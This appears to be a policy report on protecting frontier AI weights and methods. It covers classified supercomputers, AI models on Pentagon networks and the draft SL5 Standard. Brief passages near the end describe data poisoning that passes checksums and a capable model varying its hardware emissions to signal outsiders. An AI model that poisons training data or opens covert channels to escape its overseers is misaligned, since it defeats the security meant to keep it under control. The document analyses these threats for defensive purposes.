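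A few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. The access lasted several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. The contractors may have kept some answers, but they could no longer use the model, whereas WikiLeaks still had the cables after Manning lost her access.

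Need-to-know can therefore be much looser for a model's answers than for its weights, but it is still necessary. Some answers are dangerous, for example when a tester uses a model without safeguards against weapons questions. Someone who collects enough answers can also train an imitation on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that distillation on an industrial scale can bring Chinese developers within months of the American frontier, though not level with it, according to the aggregator news.baeke.info (2026). Limiting how much each account can ask would make distillation slower and easier to notice.

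Compartments may suit AI agents better than people in one respect. An agent does not retain what it read once the laboratory ends its session and deletes its working notes, as long as nobody trains a later model on the transcript.

### Secrets that fit in a notebook

Algorithmic secrets are like ordinary classified information in that researchers remember them and can explain them to a new employer. Limits on outbound traffic do not protect them, because a limit that delayed a checkpoint by weeks would delay a one-page description of a method by only a few milliseconds.

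Anthropic's ASL-3 rules focus on model weights, and its wider security programme covers other intellectual property. For training methods, the closest parallel in classified work is the compartment, which limits how many people learn a secret, as OpenAI's reported tents do. Vetting also matters more for methods than for weights, because a laboratory can revoke someone's access to a checkpoint but can't make them forget a method.

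Tents restrict the sharing of information, which is the same problem that worried the September 11 commission. Researchers often solve a problem because someone on another team has seen it before, so a laboratory that hides methods internally will sometimes have to discover the same thing twice. Safety staff outside a tent also can't object to a risky experiment they have never heard of. Reading a few safety staff into every tent would reduce that danger, but it would also create a small group who know almost everything.

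A laboratory's own models can weaken compartments too. If an internal coding assistant can search every team's code, an employee in one compartment might learn another's method by asking a reasonable question, much as Manning could read cables that had nothing to do with Iraq. The assistant should be able to search only what its user is allowed to see, and a model trained on one compartment's code should be used only there. These limits make the assistant less useful than one that can draw on the whole codebase.

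Tents therefore seem justified only for a few methods that competitors would struggle to discover, and only while those methods stay secret. A laboratory that restricted every project would slow its own research, and its staff would probably start ignoring the rules. The case for restricting raw weights is much stronger, since few people need them and the rest can do most of their work through a service.

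## Classified supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Cloud providers do not say how many AI chips their classified regions hold. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, is more open about the supercomputers at its three laboratories: Lawrence Livermore (LLNL) in California, and Los Alamos (LANL) and Sandia, both based in New Mexico. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories simulate how ageing weapons would behave. Like AI training, a large simulation runs on thousands of accelerators working together over a fast internal network. The laboratories' machines are therefore the closest precedent for an isolated training cluster, although they mainly protect weapons data, which a thief could not run elsewhere like a stolen AI model.

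### El Capitan

El Capitan, at Livermore, has 43,808 AMD MI300A processors and a theoretical peak speed of 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations per second, according to LLNL. Each MI300A combines a conventional processor and a GPU that share one memory, so programs don't have to copy data between them. In its first public speed test, the machine reached 1.742 exaflops and used about 30 megawatts (ITPro, *El Capitan powers up, becomes fastest supercomputer in the world*). It was still the world's fastest computer on three rankings in May 2026 (LLNL, *Using El Capitan Systems*).

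El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. Livermore also had to bring more electricity and cooling to the building. That 85-megawatt project was finished in 2022 for under $100 million, according to Auten and Epperly in *The Road to El Capitan*, a laboratory booklet.

LeGendre and Bertsch (2025), in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*, give the dates from 2024 onwards.

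| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | NNSA signs a contract with Cray, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) buys soon afterwards |
| 2020 | Programmers start adapting their codes on a small machine with an earlier AMD chip |
| 2022 | Livermore finishes the power and cooling upgrade |
| March to May 2024 | HPE delivers and installs the processors |
| June 2024 | Administrators get access, and the first users follow on an unclassified network |
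| October 2024 | Livermore formally accepts the machine |
| March 2025 | Livermore moves it to the classified network |

The whole process took five years and seven months, much of it spent waiting for a chip that did not exist when NNSA signed the contract. AMD launched the MI300A in December 2023, and weapons scientists had it in classified service 15 months later. Nvidia's Hopper chips took 13 or 14 months to reach classified cloud regions, so the laboratory was no faster than the cloud companies. An AI developer that bought an existing chip could avoid most of the early wait but would still need time to build the power supply.

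Livermore kept to its final schedule for the move to the classified network. Salem (2024) reports in *Wrap up* that its officials expected the move in mid-March as of December 2024, and LeGendre and Bertsch's count of jobs on the unclassified network stops on 16 March.

### From the open network to the classified one

El Capitan, the main computer for the American nuclear weapons programme, spent about nine months in Livermore's Collaboration Zone, until March 2025. This network is unclassified, and account holders can log in to it from anywhere on the internet, according to LLNL's guide for new users.

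During this open period, the manufacturers' engineers can look for faults without clearances because the machine holds nothing secret, and scientists can test it on unclassified problems. LeGendre and Bertsch list trial runs in cosmology, climate and neural networks. Livermore also had to demonstrate at least three unclassified codes from the weapons programme before the move. One of them, Ares, ran a fluid simulation on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes (individual computers) with four times the throughput of 4,096 nodes on the previous machine, Sierra.

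Some faults appear only when a machine runs at full scale. For example, when a program starts on thousands of nodes, they all search the shared storage for the same files and can overwhelm it. Livermore uses a tool called Spindle to find those files once and keep copies near the processors. El Capitan is the first machine to run Spindle by default, and making that reliable took a lot of work. Such problems are much easier to solve while outside experts can still see the logs.

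Livermore treated an earlier machine the same way. Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer, ran open science first, then moved to classified work in April 2013. After that it ran work only for the weapons programme, according to Johnston (2013).

LeGendre and Bertsch record that El Capitan's move succeeded but do not describe the steps. Livermore's other documents show some of what has to change:

- **Connections.** Users can no longer log in from the internet. They have to be on Livermore's classified network or on SecureNet, the Energy Department's classified link between sites.
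- **Accounts.** Users need a clearance and a separate authorization for the classified side.
- **Storage.** El Capitan has its own large file system, called Merced. Its unclassified sister machine uses a different one.
- **Processors and operating system.** These stay, and nothing published suggests that Livermore replaced any of the processors.

Wiping the machine before it moves to the classified network would mainly serve to remove any malicious code that arrived during the open period. Secrecy does not require a wipe, because unclassified data may enter a classified network. Reinstalling the software would remove most malicious code, but code hidden in firmware might survive, and the public documents do not describe how Livermore checks for it. An AI developer that copied this life cycle should reinstall the firmware too, and should use the open period only for test runs with small models,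 because any valuable weights trained then would be exposed.

Moving a machine back to unclassified work is harder because it has stored secrets by then. Operators of Sandia's Red Storm, which entered service in 2005, could switch a large middle section between classified and unclassified work, while each end had its own storage and login computers. The middle section had no disks, so there was much less to clear. El Capitan would be harder to switch because it has fast storage units, called Rabbits, close to its processors.

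In practice, the laboratories now treat a supercomputer's move to a classified network as permanent. They have little reason to reverse it, because supercomputers at Los Alamos last only three to five years and most of that time has passed when the classified work ends. An AI developer would have more reason to reconnect an isolated cluster, since it might want to use the chips to serve customers after a training run of a few months.

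### Smaller machines on every network

Livermore has a machine of El Capitan's design on each of its three main networks and installed a smaller test machine on each one in 2022.

| Network | Who can reach it | Main machine | Peak speed, petaflops | Test machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration Zone | Account holders anywhere on the internet | Tuolumne | 294 | Tioga |
| Restricted Zone | Account holders inside the laboratory or on its private network | RZAdams | 32 | RZVernal |
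| Classified network | Cleared users inside the laboratory or on SecureNet | El Capitan | 2,793 | Tenaya |

A programmer might write a new version of a code on Tuolumne, find most of the errors there, and then send it to the classified side through Livermore's File Interchange Service. Only the final runs, with secret data, need El Capitan. All the machines run the same operating system, so a program that works on one should need few changes on another. Livermore maintains the operating system itself, which, according to Auten and Epperly, should also let the laboratory run El Capitan for at least ten years. Livermore tries out updates on a fourth early machine, Hetchy, before they reach El Capitan.

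The test machines let programmers start preparing their codes long before El Capitan arrived. In *El Capitan Update*, Draeger (2025) lists a series of small AMD systems from 2020 onwards, each with a newer chip than the last, and calls them critical to that preparation. Tuolumne is large enough to have ranked tenth among the world's supercomputers.

Livermore's previous generation of supercomputers had the same arrangement, with Sierra on the classified side and a smaller machine, Lassen, on the open side. The laboratory announced their retirement together, according to LLNL's *Technical Bulletins Catalog*.

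Sister machines would let an AI developer employ researchers who cannot be cleared to use its isolated cluster. Foreign nationals can get accounts on Livermore's open machines after extra checks, so people who could never get an ordinary clearance can still contribute to codes that later run in isolation. A developer could likewise let most of its researchers experiment with small models on an open cluster and admit only a few people to the isolated one.

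The laboratories can use open sister clusters because many of their codes are unclassified and the secrets are mostly in the input data. The code that trains a frontier model, however, contains the developer's best methods. An open sister cluster would therefore protect the large model's weights but expose the methods used to train it, unless the developer secured the sister cluster nearly as strictly as the main one.

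### Who can use the classified machines

A user of El Capitan needs a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret. The network carries Secret Restricted Data, which the department's lower clearance, L, does not cover. Livermore's *New Account Setup* describes the other steps. Livermore staff must get an authorization that matches their part of the organization, and the laboratory manages these authorizations annually. Users from Los Alamos and Sandia apply through a shared form. New users collect their first password in person, or receive it by post if they work elsewhere.

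To log in, users enter a username, a PIN and a code from a small electronic token. The same token works on the open network with a different PIN. Someone who stole a token would still need the PIN for the classified network and a terminal on it.

The Energy Department puts the most sensitive kinds of weapons data into numbered categories called Sigmas, some of which need separate approval in addition to a Q clearance. Livermore has a separate network, with its own supercomputer, for Secret information that is not about nuclear weapons. At Los Alamos, some nuclear data is so sensitive that staff store it on magnetic tapes instead of on an accessible network.

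Los Alamos has also built a chatbot called Terrier that searches more than two million documents on its classified network. LANL's *The knowledge issue* (2026) says one difficulty was ensuring that users had the clearance and need-to-know for particular files. Terrier returns results from documents, so it can in principle check whether a user may see each one. A model trained on the same documents could not do this reliably, because it would mix what it learned from all of them. Livermore has nonetheless planned AI assistants trained on classified data, according to LLNL (2024).

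Manufacturers' staff remain important after installation. HPE's workers installed El Capitan, and experts from HPE and AMD worked with the laboratories to prepare the software. Once a machine moves to the classified side, a manufacturer's engineer needs a clearance or an escort to work on it. Contracts for the largest NNSA machines typically have the manufacturer station cleared support staff on site, which partly avoids the problem of escorts who don't understand the work.

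Livermore normally bans phones and other electronics from the room that houses El Capitan. But it let a journalist photograph the machine at the dedication ceremony in January 2025, according to ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025). The machine was still on the open network then, which presumably made the exception easier to allow.

The three laboratories share the biggest machines. Projects apply for time on El Capitan through formal proposals, and their staff can work from their home laboratory over SecureNet. Livermore is also the main data centre for the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing service for the weapons programme (LLNL (2026)). El Capitan is therefore isolated in the same sense as SIPRNet, since its security depends partly on the offices connected to it. This seems a sensible trade for most purposes,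 because avoiding the network link would mean building three $600 million machines.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

Los Alamos inaugurated a supercomputer called Venado in April 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a conventional processor with a Hopper GPU, and 920 chips without GPUs. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, gives its speed as about 10 exaflops. That figure is for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so it can't be compared directly with El Capitan's, which is for the high-precision arithmetic of simulations.

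In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install on Venado one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share the model. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised selective review of each use and advice on AI safety from its researchers with clearances.

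The weights arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025. According to Vox, an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Vox appears to be the only original source for this detail, which the laboratory's announcement of the launch does not mention. But carrying the weights by hand makes sense, because it avoids sending a company's most valuable files over a network.

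On 28 August 2025, LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado supercomputer* (2025) confirmed that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. OpenAI's chief product officer visited that day.

It is less clear when the machine changed networks. Vox dates the move to August, but the laboratory said that month that it had happened "earlier this year". LANL's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, already described the move as under way. The laboratory is more likely to be right about its own machine, though the move may have taken months, with weapons research starting only in August. If Vox is right, the weights spent about three months on a machine that scientists were still using for open research.

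OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos within weeks of its public release in April 2025 and was in classified use by August at the latest, whereas the isolated GPT-4 service took 22 months to reach approved use. Los Alamos had the advantage of already owning a suitable machine, and it didn't have to offer a commercial service to many agencies.

Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, as they would any chatbot. The laboratory's planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Officials did not let the reporter question the model.

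The laboratory's magazine confirmed in spring 2026 that OpenAI models had been running on Venado for about a year. No public announcement appears to name a model newer than o3 on Venado. Each new version would presumably need another delivery, so users of an isolated model may fall behind the public without deliveries every few months.

The announcements also omit the custody details an AI developer would most want to know: who at Los Alamos can copy the weights, whether the files stay encrypted in storage, and what happens to them when the agreement ends. Laboratory staff control the hardware, so OpenAI has to trust them as customers of a classified cloud trust its operators. The arrangement shows that a developer will hand its weights to a government site under guard, but it does not show that the site protects them to RAND's SL5 level. It also covers only running a finished model, not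 training one.

In its first year Venado had supported work on materials, disease and the electricity grid, and Vox reports that the change of network cut off a number of scientific projects. The laboratory said it had always planned to move the machine, but Mark Chadwick, one of its associate directors, said in May 2025 that the pace of AI had made this happen quickly.

### Mission, Vision and the Genesis Mission

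Los Alamos plans two new machines, both built by HPE with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Mission will do only classified work and will replace Crossroads, an older weapons machine. HPE says Mission will have four times the performance of the previous system. Vision will succeed Venado for unclassified research, including training AI models. Nvidia says scientists will be able to test methods on Vision before using them in more sensitive work.

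Buying two machines, one classified and one open, lets open research continue when classified work expands. It also costs more, and the classified machine may still need a period of open testing when it arrives.

The schedule for Mission and Vision is uncertain. NNSA now expects Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), while Nvidia gives 2027 for both. NNSA's dates seem safer because it is the customer and has less reason to be optimistic. Vox expected both machines in summer 2026, but the delivery Los Alamos expected that summer was the first server with Nvidia's Vera processor, for a test bed, according to LANL's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026).

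Livermore is also adding capacity. Lynx, a new cluster for everyday simulation, entered production by June 2026 and will take some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). The laboratory is still working out how AI will fit into the cluster's use. In bulletins to users, the laboratory also mentions language models added on the classified side.

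The wider programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department announced in late 2025. Vox describes it as a $320 million effort to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams has presented the two Los Alamos machines as the kind of partnership the programme calls for.

Most of the department's new AI hardware is for open science. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory* counted seven contracts for Nvidia and two for AMD by October 2025. Of these nine machines, only Mission is for classified work. Five of the others are for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and two for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which mainly publish their research. Argonne's Solstice, with a planned 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, would have more than twice as many processors as El Capitan, so the department's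 nearest equivalent to a frontier training cluster will be unclassified.

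## AI models on classified networks, from running them to training them

OpenAI had finished training both the model at Los Alamos and the GPT-4 model that Microsoft isolated for the intelligence agencies before the models were moved to those systems. The Pentagon's classified networks also run commercial models that companies trained elsewhere. In 2026, defence officials began planning to let companies also train their models on classified data. A developer that wanted to protect its weights would have to go further and train the model in isolation from the start.

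### Claude, Palantir and Amazon

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 had gone live a month earlier, but the agencies had not yet approved it for real work.

That November Anthropic announced a wider offer to defence and intelligence agencies with AWS and Palantir, a defence software company. Anthropic provided the model. Palantir provided the platform, which organises a customer's data and passes the relevant parts to the model. AWS provided the underlying Secret cloud, accredited at Impact Level 6 (IL6). This arrangement let Anthropic reach Secret users without building a classified data centre, but it also made Claude a component of another company's product and therefore harder to remove later.

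The best-known of these products is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other models then processed the data, for example to identify possible military targets.

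A model used this way can process classified text without being trained on it. Suppose an analyst asks which roads near a certain bridge are open. The platform finds recent reports on the bridge that the analyst is allowed to see and adds them to the question. Claude writes an answer from that text, but its weights don't change. Once the session ends and the system deletes its records, nothing from the reports remains in the model.

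Fortune (2026) describes companies that sell this layer between models and confidential data. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of one of them, Ask Sage, estimated the market at about $2 billion, though he has a business interest in a high figure. The companies' customers worry that a model will learn secrets during training and reveal them to unauthorized people.

### The May 2026 agreements

Several companies supplied GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, but at first only Anthropic's models were also used in the Pentagon's classified workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told AI companies that the military wanted advanced models on both classified and unclassified networks. Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*,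 citing Reuters, adds that officials wanted fewer restrictions on users.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI at IL6 and Impact Level 7 (IL7) for what the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls "lawful operational use". IL7 means environments above IL6. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Of the eight, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection develop models; Microsoft, AWS and Oracle run clouds; and Nvidia makes chips.

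The announcement gave no dates or payments. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had authorization to deploy. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July a letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), criticised the lack of public information about how the military uses these tools.

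By September, models from at least two of the new suppliers were in use on Maven. Michael told reporters that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was defending the decision to drop Claude, so this is weak evidence about the models' quality, but it suggests that both were running. There seems to be no public confirmation that Google's or Reflection's models have entered classified service under the agreements.

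### Replacing Claude took seven months

The Pentagon wanted more suppliers partly because it had fallen out with Anthropic. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic asked for two exceptions. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance of Americans would violate their fundamental rights. Pentagon officials argued that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael later said that contractors who build weapons cannot depend on a model whose terms forbid weapons development.

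On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to move its work to another provider (Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026)). In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

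On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. But the BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and still in use around the end of September, including for operations against Iran. Perhaps most Maven users had switched while a few functions still relied on Claude. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than seven months after Hegseth's order and over five weeks after his deadline. In November Michael made the narrower claim that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain.

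The courts did little to change the timetable. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California sided with the company on one designation, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In October, 17 former officials urged the appeals court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

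Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play". Her explanation is plausible. GPT-5.2 had reached Microsoft's classified regions only five weeks after its release, so most of the seven months probably went on the software, approvals and working habits around the model. The delay also had non-technical causes. The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order, which was a bad time to change an intelligence tool, and a former official told the BBC that there was concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

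Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. An isolated training cluster could have the same problem, since developers use models to write code and score other models' answers. If they found a flaw in one of those models, they couldn't switch to another over the internet. They should therefore keep at least two approved models inside the cluster, connected to their software in the same way.

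### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes this as the first known sign that makers of large language models might train on such data. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

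The plan, as The Decoder and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describe it, has roughly four parts.

1. The Pentagon first tests how well the models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.
2. A copy of a company's finished model goes into a data centre accredited for classified projects.
3. Training there adjusts the copy's weights using secret material, which might include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.
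4. The Pentagon remains the only owner of the data. Company staff can see it only in rare cases, and only with the right clearance.

Training an existing model further on classified data would need far less computing than making a new model. Suppose pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and the classified collection held 10 billion. One pass through the collection would take about 1/1,500 of the computing. If pretraining used 100,000 chips for 90 days, the extra training would use 1,000 chips for six days. Microsoft says its classified H200 installations can scale to thousands of chips, so existing regions could probably handle this. Reinforcement learning could need much more computing.

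The restriction on company staff may be a bigger obstacle. When a training run goes wrong, engineers often read samples of the data to find out why. Most of the people who know the model best could not read the classified data. They could rehearse on unclassified data in the same format, as Livermore's programmers do on its open machines, but some faults would appear only with the real data.

Public accounts of the plan make clear who owns the data but not who owns the adjusted weights. Those weights would combine a company's most valuable product with the government's secrets. The government would almost certainly treat them as classified, because someone might extract secrets from them. The company then couldn't move them to its own systems or use them for other customers. It would also have to trust the government site with its original weights, much as OpenAI trusts Los Alamos.

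There appears to be no public report that this training has begun. Livermore has also planned assistants trained on classified data but has not announced that any are in service.

The "military-tuned" models mentioned in news reports are versions on GenAI.mil, which TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* names as ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved its ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing. Vincent does not explain how the companies tuned the models. Tuning could mean anything from a new set of instructions to further training on military documents, which would presumably have been unclassified, so these models are not evidence that the plan is already under way.

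A model is also much less useful if it cannot connect to the user's other software. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox. The Pentagon says users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. Both statements may be true if some users have tools that others lack. An AI developer planning an isolated cluster should expect similar complaints from its researchers unless it brings in the tools along with the models.

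### Secrets that a model might repeat

Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that if the whole department used the same model trained on classified data, it might reveal secrets to staff who lacked the right clearance. The public would not have access to the military version.

Training mixes the contents of many reports into a model's weights, so software can no longer check whether a user is allowed to see each report. If one report came from a human spy, an analyst without access to such sources might ask an innocent question about a foreign army and get an answer that points to the spy.

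The Pentagon could reduce the risk in several ways:

- **Limit the users.** Only people with access to everything in the training data could use the model. This is the safest method, but it could leave very few users.
- **Train several versions.** Each group would get a model trained only on what its members may see. Three compartments already produce eight combinations of access, and someone would have to keep every version up to date.
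- **Teach the model to refuse.** Further training could discourage it from discussing certain subjects. This is the cheapest method and probably the weakest, since a user can rephrase a question or approach the subject indirectly.
- **Keep the most sensitive material out of the weights.** The model would train on data that all its users may see, and look up the rest for each user when needed, as the Los Alamos chatbot Terrier does.

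Keeping the most sensitive material out of the training data seems the most practical choice, but a model that only looks up reports may miss patterns it could have learned by training on thousands of them.

Even looking up documents does not remove the problem completely. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom described a hypothetical AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected. When someone asks which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, the system combines the sources into a list of military weaknesses that no single document contained. Lee sells security products, but people who handle secrets worried about this long before AI. AI makes the risk more serious because a model can combine sources in seconds for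 anyone who asks.

### Weights that come from outside

All the known and planned work on classified networks starts from weights that a company trained somewhere else.

| Work on a classified network | Where the weights come from | Publicly known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Running a finished model | Outside | Claude, ChatGPT and Grok on Maven; o3 on Venado |
| Further training on classified data | Outside, then changed inside | Planned, with no public report of a start |
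| Pretraining a frontier model | Inside | None |

Isolation that starts after training protects the customer's secrets but does little to protect the weights. OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos in locked cases under armed guard, but the company was also serving customers over the internet from its own copies, which a thief could have targeted instead. Michael says the Pentagon's new suppliers also include open-source ones. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so isolating it protects only the data users give it.

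Sabotage can also enter the classified network inside an apparently normal file. If an attacker had corrupted the training data at the company, a checksum would confirm that the file matched the company's version but would not detect the resulting flaw.

No public source appears to describe anyone pretraining a frontier model in classified isolation. The closest plan is a service that CoreWeave and Leidos want to offer inside SCIFs, which would include training but does not exist yet. El Capitan could pretrain a smaller model, but its known neural network trials took place before it joined the classified network.

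A small training programme would be easy to keep secret, but outsiders would probably notice the power supply and chip order that a frontier run needs.

Government agencies have had little reason to pretrain models in isolation. Most pretraining text is public, so they can buy a model already trained on it and add their secrets afterwards, at a tiny fraction of the cost. They want to protect their own reports and questions, while theft of the weights mainly hurts the supplier. A developer that wanted to pretrain in isolation would therefore probably have to pay for it alone, unless the government decided to share the cost because the theft of a frontier model would threaten national security.

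## The SL5 Standard: classified rules rewritten for AI laboratories

No government rulebook applies to a company that trains a frontier model in isolation with its own money. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the most direct attempt to write rules for that case. It adapts the government's rules for classified buildings, networks and staff to an AI laboratory. Comparing it with those rules shows fairly precisely what a private company can copy and what it can only imitate.

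### Who wrote it

The authors are Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a researcher credited only as Guy. They worked for the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that Reiner runs. Thiergart said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that the task force had around 40 people, and by March 2026 its technical side alone had 100. Thiergart has since founded a separate organisation, Security Level 5, to continue the work, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

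The acknowledgements name security staff from the leading laboratories, including Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, three of his colleagues, and Dane Stuckey, who holds the top security post at OpenAI. They also name Vijay Bolina, who formerly held the same post at Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director. According to a note, the people listed do not necessarily endorse everything in the document. No laboratory appears to have publicly committed to following the standard.

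The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. It is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls, keeping NIST's general rules and specifying details they leave open. For example, NIST requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organisation choose the actions. The overlay tells developers to concentrate on operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys. A web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, updated on 4 June 2026, has 43 controls, the same number as the March draft.

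The draft is mainly intended for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. The task force expects such a laboratory to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption makes isolation much easier, because serving customers needs a constant outside connection more than any other step does. A developer that also wanted to sell the model would have to keep a copy outside the isolated network, and the standard would not protect that copy.

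### The network and the Weight Enclaves

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to external networks. Researchers can reach it from offices in other cities over encrypted links, but every office must meet the same rules as the data centre. The draft calls the network air-gapped, though strictly speaking the links between cities rely on encryption for separation, as SIPRNet's do.

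This network contains one or more Weight Enclaves, which are isolated inner networks that hold the weights and every system that touches them directly, including those for training, running and studying the model. Each enclave must fit in a single building. Two enclaves may not connect directly, and staff must carry any large transfer between them on encrypted drives.

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to train a protected model further, and the weights are in a data centre in Texas.

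1. She enters a secure room through a vestibule with interlocking doors. Her phone stays outside, because the rules ban wireless devices.
2. She writes the training code on the SL5 Network and tries it on a less sensitive model.
3. The laboratory tests the code and signs it. A digital signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since.
4. The signed code enters the Weight Enclave, where the accelerators check the signature before running it.
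5. Logs and test scores come out over a link with a fixed maximum speed. The new weights stay inside.

The standard bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so if a run fails, a researcher has to correct the code outside and have it tested and signed again. A five-minute fix could take a day. To limit these delays, the standard allows much looser rules in the rest of the SL5 Network, where AI agents can write and run experiments without full human review as long as the experiments stay in confined machines with few privileges.

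Outside data goes first to a separate staging area. Software screens it for text or images designed to corrupt a model, and people review what the software flags. The task force concedes that current detection methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker. Its screening requirement is partly a commitment to fund research.

The draft requires all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area to travel through guarded conduit (a protected distribution system), which is practical only between neighbouring buildings. This does not fit well with remote offices. The draft's overview mentions such conduit only for nearby connections, so the rule may not be meant to cover a model's answers sent to another city. The next version needs to be clear on this, because remote work depends on it.

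### Encryptors, racks and chips

Each connection between sites needs at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, following the NSA's Rule of Two. Each must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for encryption devices. They should fail closed, so that a broken encryptor stops traffic instead of letting it through unprotected. This makes the link safer but less reliable. If each of the four encryptors on a link were out of service 0.1% of the time, the link would be down for about 35 hours a year. The task force has not yet worked out how to add backups.

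Racks in a Weight Enclave that process protected models need 100 decibels of radio shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, in addition to shielding for the whole secure area. The rack shielding protects against ordinary eavesdropping and against the possibility that a capable model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside. No classified network was designed with the second threat in mind. The task force is unsure whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

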